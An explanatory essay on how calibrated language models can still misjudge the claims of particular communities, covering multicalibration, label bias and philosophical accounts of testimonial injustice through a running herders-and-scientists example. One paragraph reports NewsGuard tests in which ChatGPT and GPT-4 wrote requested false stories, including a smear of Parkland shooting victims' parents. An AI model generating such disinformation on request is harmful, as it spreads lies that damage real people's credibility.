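Suppose a model reads 1,000 claims, 800 from scientists and 200 from herders, and gives each a 70% chance of being true. If 520 of the scientists' claims and 180 of the herders' claims are true, the total is 700, so the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch. But the scientists were right 65% of the time and the herders 90%, so the model overestimated the scientists by five points and underestimated the herders by 20. The errors cancel because the scientists' error was a quarter the size but applied to four times as many claims.

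The discount matters when the two groups disagree. If a herder and a scientist contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, the model weights them equally and assigns each answer a probability of 50%. With the correct weights and independent errors, the herder's answer would have a probability of about 83% (odds of 9 to about 1.9).

The 20-point gap has at least two possible explanations. The model may give the herders' testimony too little weight. If it started from even odds, a confidence of 70% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, when the correct ratio is 9. But the model could also use the correct ratio and still reach 70% because it judged the claims implausible and wrongly started at 21%. Researchers could check by attributing the same claims to scientists. If the model's confidence rose, that would show that it depends on who is speaking.

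Testing each group separately would expose the gap, but a group's average can hide errors too. Suppose another 200 claims come from herders, half about grazing and half about disease. The herders watch the grass every day and are right about grazing 95% of the time, but they have no laboratory and are right about disease only 45% of the time. Overall they are right 140 times out of 200, so a model that gives every claim a 70% chance of being true is calibrated for herders as a group. But it is off by 25 points on each topic. It underrates them on grazing, where they are experts, and overrates them on disease, where believing them could mean treating sick animals with the wrong drug.

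A developer also has to know which claims were true, but in practice developers measure calibration against labels, which are somebody's judgements of what was true. Suppose a developer labels a claim true only if official records confirm it, and the records confirm 100 of the herders' original 180 true claims because no official visited the places the other 80 were about. A model calibrated to those labels would give the herders' claims a probability of 50%, which is 40 points too low. Starting from even odds, that is a likelihood ratio of 1, so the herders' word would not change the model's estimate at all. The model would still appear perfectly calibrated in any further test against the same records.

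### Why honesty doesn't correct the estimate

An honest model asserts only what it represents as true, with the confidence it has. Honesty would help if the model were 90% confident in the herders but said 70% to please an official. In these examples, though, the model's actual confidence is 70% or 50%, so it is honestly reporting a mistaken estimate.

An honest model could still warn users about weak evidence, for instance by saying that it relied on official records and that officials rarely visited the herders' land. But it can give such a warning only if it can identify how it reached its estimate, and models often can't. Schuster and colleagues found that models sometimes said they trusted one source more and then followed the other. In the Learn2Discern test, models misjudged some news outlets and often failed to act on their own ratings. Honest reporting would not have fixed either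 problem.

General caution can worsen a discount. If the model lowered its confidence in every claim from 70% to 60%, it would underrate the herders who are right 90% of the time by 30 percentage points instead of 20.

### Calibration for many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. One of their examples is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. The figure may be right on average, but it hurts the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. For claims, this means that for every group g and every confidence level v,

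$$\left| P(\text{true} \mid g, v) - v \right| \le \alpha$$

Here $P(\text{true} \mid g, v)$ is the share of true claims among those from group g that received confidence v, and α is the largest error allowed. The full definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group. If α is five percentage points, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every claim just passes for scientists who are right 65% of the time, but fails for herders who are right 90% of the time.

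The algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a confidence level where the average error is too large, then shifts all the predictions there to remove the error. It would raise confidence in the herders' grazing claims from 70% to 95% and lower confidence in their disease claims from 70% to 45%. It has to keep checking because groups overlap, so a correction for herders can upset the calibration of all claims about disease.

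The process eventually stops because each correction reduces the model's average squared error by at least a minimum amount, and that error can't fall below zero. To calculate it, count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and square the difference from the stated probability. When the model gives all the grazing and disease claims 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. After the two corrections it is

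$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{2} \approx 0.15$$

Removing the discount therefore made the model more accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, multicalibration can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy, so developers have a reason to want it even if they care little about fairness.

### Multicalibration in language models

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models' answers in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They point out that even a perfectly calibrated model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of American states. Questions don't come sorted into groups, so they grouped similar questions automatically and also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. Their confidence scores were more accurate and better calibrated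 than those from existing methods.

A later experiment found errors that cancelled out much as in the herders' example. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated how likely a small model, Qwen3-8B, was to have answered test questions correctly. After they calibrated these estimates by topic, computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80% had an average estimate of 76.1%, and 74.7% of those answers were correct.

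The researchers then sorted these answers by the reasoning Qwen had written before giving them. Qwen was right 50.0% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% of the time otherwise. Calibrating by written reasoning as well as topic reduced the average squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% across four sets of questions, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

Researchers are also trying to make the method easier to use. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to models that choose the better of two answers. It aims to correct biases even against groups that nobody has named, if the model's internal representation of the answers reveals the pattern of errors. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version for very large datasets. This version improved a standard measure of calibration for 86.0% of more than 120 models on its developers' own platform.

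None of these studies sorted other people's claims by the community that made them, as a developer would have to do for the herders. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) does compare more than 100 languages. Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language. These results cover the models' confidence in their own answers, not their distrust of a speaker. But an overconfident model will probably be too slow to change its answer when a speaker of the language corrects it.

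### Groups, data and labels

Someone has to choose the groups, and a discount can go unnoticed if the groups are broad. Suppose the scientists are strong on the subjects where the herders are weak, and vice versa, and each group makes 100 claims on each subject. The table shows how often each group is right.

| | Grazing | Disease | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Scientists | 45% | 95% | 70% |
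| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A model that gives every claim a 70% probability is calibrated for herders, for scientists, for grazing and for disease, but it is wrong by 25 points in all four combinations of source and topic. The algorithm would find nothing to correct unless the developer included a group such as "herders on grazing". As *MCGrad* points out, defining such groups by hand gets harder as the number of relevant characteristics grows.

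Small communities also provide less data. With 200 claims, a developer can measure a 90% success rate to within about four percentage points. Dividing those claims among two subjects and five confidence levels leaves 20 in each combination, and the margin grows to about 13 points. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the algorithm can then correct for chance patterns as if they were real errors. They reduce this risk by correcting all the predictions above or below a given confidence level together, so that each correction uses more examples.

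Hébert-Johnson and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how many labelled examples their algorithm needs. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\log |C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\, \gamma^{3/2}}$$

where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. The logarithm grows slowly, so adding more groups of similar size costs little. But if the smallest group is a tenth as large, the limit rises about 32-fold. Protecting many large communities may therefore take less data than protecting one small one.

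Bad labels are a more serious problem, because multicalibration can use them to make a model discount accurate claims. Suppose a model correctly assigns 90% confidence to the herders' 200 claims, but the official records used as labels confirm only 100. The algorithm would treat the model's confidence as an error and lower it to 50%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method doesn't address unfair data, and Detommaso and colleagues take the labels as given.

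The developer could correct this by sending someone to check a random sample of the 100 unconfirmed claims. If 20 out of 25 turned out to be true, which is the average result to expect here, the developer could estimate that about 80 of the 100 were true, bringing the herders' success rate back to 90%. Ignoring the unconfirmed claims would instead make the herders seem infallible, because all the remaining claims would be true.

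### Whether an accurate weight can wrong someone

Fricker recommends a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer who suspects that prejudice has lowered their opinion of a speaker should raise it to compensate. Multicalibration makes a similar correction mechanically. For the herders who were right 90% of the time, it would raise the model's confidence in their claims from 70% to 90%.

*Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?* objects that Fricker hasn't shown how such a virtue could correct the problem. The objection is stronger for people, who can seldom measure their own prejudices, than for a developer with good labels, who can measure a model's error directly. But a developer could still correct too broadly. If the developer multiplied the odds by the same amount on disease, the model's confidence in the herders would rise from 70% to 90%, twice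 their actual success rate.

A hearer's virtue also can't repair an exchange in which the speaker withholds information. Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, uses the term testimonial void for cases in which a person does this because of prejudice. A model that gave herders vaguer answers than it gave scientists would raise a similar problem, and changing how it weighed the herders' claims wouldn't solve it.

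Elizabeth Anderson, who described the structural form of testimonial injustice, doubts that virtuous hearers are enough to prevent it. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), she argues that even unprejudiced hearers who rely on reasonable signs of knowledge, such as education or standard grammar, can disadvantage people whom society unjustly denied an education. Suppose the herders are often wrong about disease because the government never built schools or veterinary clinics in their region. An accurate model would give their claims about disease little weight, so the earlier neglect would now also reduce their influence.

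Giving the herders more weight than they deserve would endanger their animals. Anderson instead proposes institutional remedies, including fair access to education and more contact between social groups. For the herders, this might mean veterinary training and officials who visit the land and record what they find. Fricker similarly argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that bodies such as the police and complaints panels also need the virtue of testimonial justice, because people who can't get a fair hearing can't contest wrongful treatment. AI developers could apply this by letting communities challenge the records used to test a model.

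Other philosophers argue that a belief can be objectionable even when the statistics support it. Tamar Gendler discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a white woman gave him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men at the club were attendants, her guess was likely to be correct. Gendler argues that people in a racially unequal society must either ignore real statistical differences between groups or absorb them along with associations that distort how they see individuals.

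Rima Basu argues that a belief itself can wrong the person it is about. One of her examples is a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip poorly because of statistics about Black diners. On her view, the diner can have a complaint even if the statistics are sound, because people owe one another care in what they believe as well as how they act.

Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, describes another way an accurate judgement can wrong someone. Kelly is a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent. A colleague, Alex, is prejudiced against Black people and in favour of upper-class people. The two prejudices cancel out, so Alex gives Kelly exactly the credibility the evidence supports. Luzzi argues that this is still testimonial injustice, because prejudice shaped the judgement.

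Suppose Kelly's word deserves a likelihood ratio of 9, but Alex halves it because Kelly is Black and doubles it because of Kelly's accent. The two errors cancel, so Alex starts from even odds and reaches the correct 90%. But Alex would reach 82% on the word of an equally reliable Black colleague without the accent, and 95% on the word of an equally reliable white colleague with it. Testing for multicalibration across race and accent could reveal these errors, but testing only people like Kelly would not.

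### The case for accuracy alone

Fricker's rule is that hearers should match credibility to the evidence, so one could reply to these arguments that accuracy is all a hearer owes. An example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues supports this reply. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The rainy city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's, though they were just as sunny. The forecaster can answer that nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

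In the same way, a calibrated model will give a herder who happens to be right about a disease less credibility than a scientist who is also right. If nothing distinguished the herder's claim from similar claims that were wrong, giving it more weight would have been a lucky guess. Someone who acted on every such claim would usually be wrong.

The reply also works well for Franklin. He told the woman that the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he wasn't wearing one. She had better evidence than the proportion of Black men at the club who worked there, and she ignored it. The waiter is a harder case because he has only the statistics. A defender of accuracy can say that the waiter may hold the estimate but must serve the diner as well as anyone else, and that any wrong would be in treating the diner worse. Basu would disagree, and more data about tipping wouldn't settle the disagreement.

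A model's accuracy depends on how much evidence it collects. A model that knows only how often herders in general are right about disease can be calibrated when it gives each herder's claim a 45% chance of being right. If one herder has been right in 19 cases out of 20, a model that looked up this record would give that herder much more weight. Both models could be calibrated, but the one that checked the record would be more useful and fairer to the herder.

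*Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* locates the wrong of testimonial injustice in a hearer's inability to justify their response to the speaker, which offers a way to judge when relying on the group average is acceptable. A developer could reasonably tell the herder that it used the average because no individual record existed. Using the average despite having such a record would be much harder to justify. Accuracy and respect are both reasons to look at the individual's record, so a developer can decide to do so without settling the whole dispute.

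### Whether a model commits the injustice or passes it on

*Equity Bias* (2026) states that AI systems commit testimonial injustice, and Mollema (2025) refers to the automation of testimonial prejudice. Kay and colleagues distinguish two forms of testimonial injustice. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model reproduces prejudices from its training data and becomes an "unwitting perpetrator". In manipulative testimonial injustice, people deliberately use a model to discredit others, for example by generating degrading images of an ethnic group.

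Their main evidence for amplification comes from tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. In January 2023, NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 prompts based on known false stories, and the model complied with 80. Two months later, GPT-4 complied with all 100. One text repeated the lie that parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were actors. Such texts could hurt the parents' credibility, but because NewsGuard had asked for the false stories, the tests show that the models would repeat a smear on request, not that they gave the parents' word little weight.

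Kay and colleagues add that the harm depends on people giving the algorithm too much credibility and believing it over the person it discredits. This suggests that the model often passes prejudice from the people who wrote its training data to the people who read its answers. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, describes something similar in hospitals, where a system that comes between patient and doctor can unjustifiably lower the patient's credibility with the doctor, who then fails to believe the patient.

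Under Fricker's definition, a model could commit the injustice itself only if it were prejudiced in her sense, meaning that it resisted evidence because of an ethically bad feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example that Fricker takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon, a boy from a small rural community, grows up believing that women are worse than men at abstract thought. He isn't irrational while he meets no evidence against this belief, but if he keeps it after studying alongside very capable women at university, it has become a prejudice.

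A model trained on text that rarely mentions skilled herders is like Solomon before university. Researchers can test how it responds to evidence by showing it the herders' track record. In Guan's river village, most models trusted the forecaster with the better record more, though they trusted him less if he credited a spirit. If a model could state the herders' record correctly but still gave their claims far too little weight, it would be resisting evidence much as a prejudiced person does. The test couldn't show whether the model had any feeling about herders.

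The herders may not need an answer to that question. *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice because of the wider structures in which people form their judgements, even when the hearer isn't to blame. On that view, a model without feelings could contribute to an injustice whose causes include missing schools, incomplete records and the choice of training text. But this broader definition gives less guidance on who should put things right.

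*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. If the same is true of the weights behind those assertions, the people to question are those who build, test and release the model. A developer who has never measured how the model treats herders may have made an innocent or careless mistake, but leaving the 20-point gap in place after finding it is a decision. A developer who has too few claims to correct the gap reliably can explain that to the herders. One who could correct it but assumes that herders have nothing worth hearing has the kind of prejudice Fricker describes.
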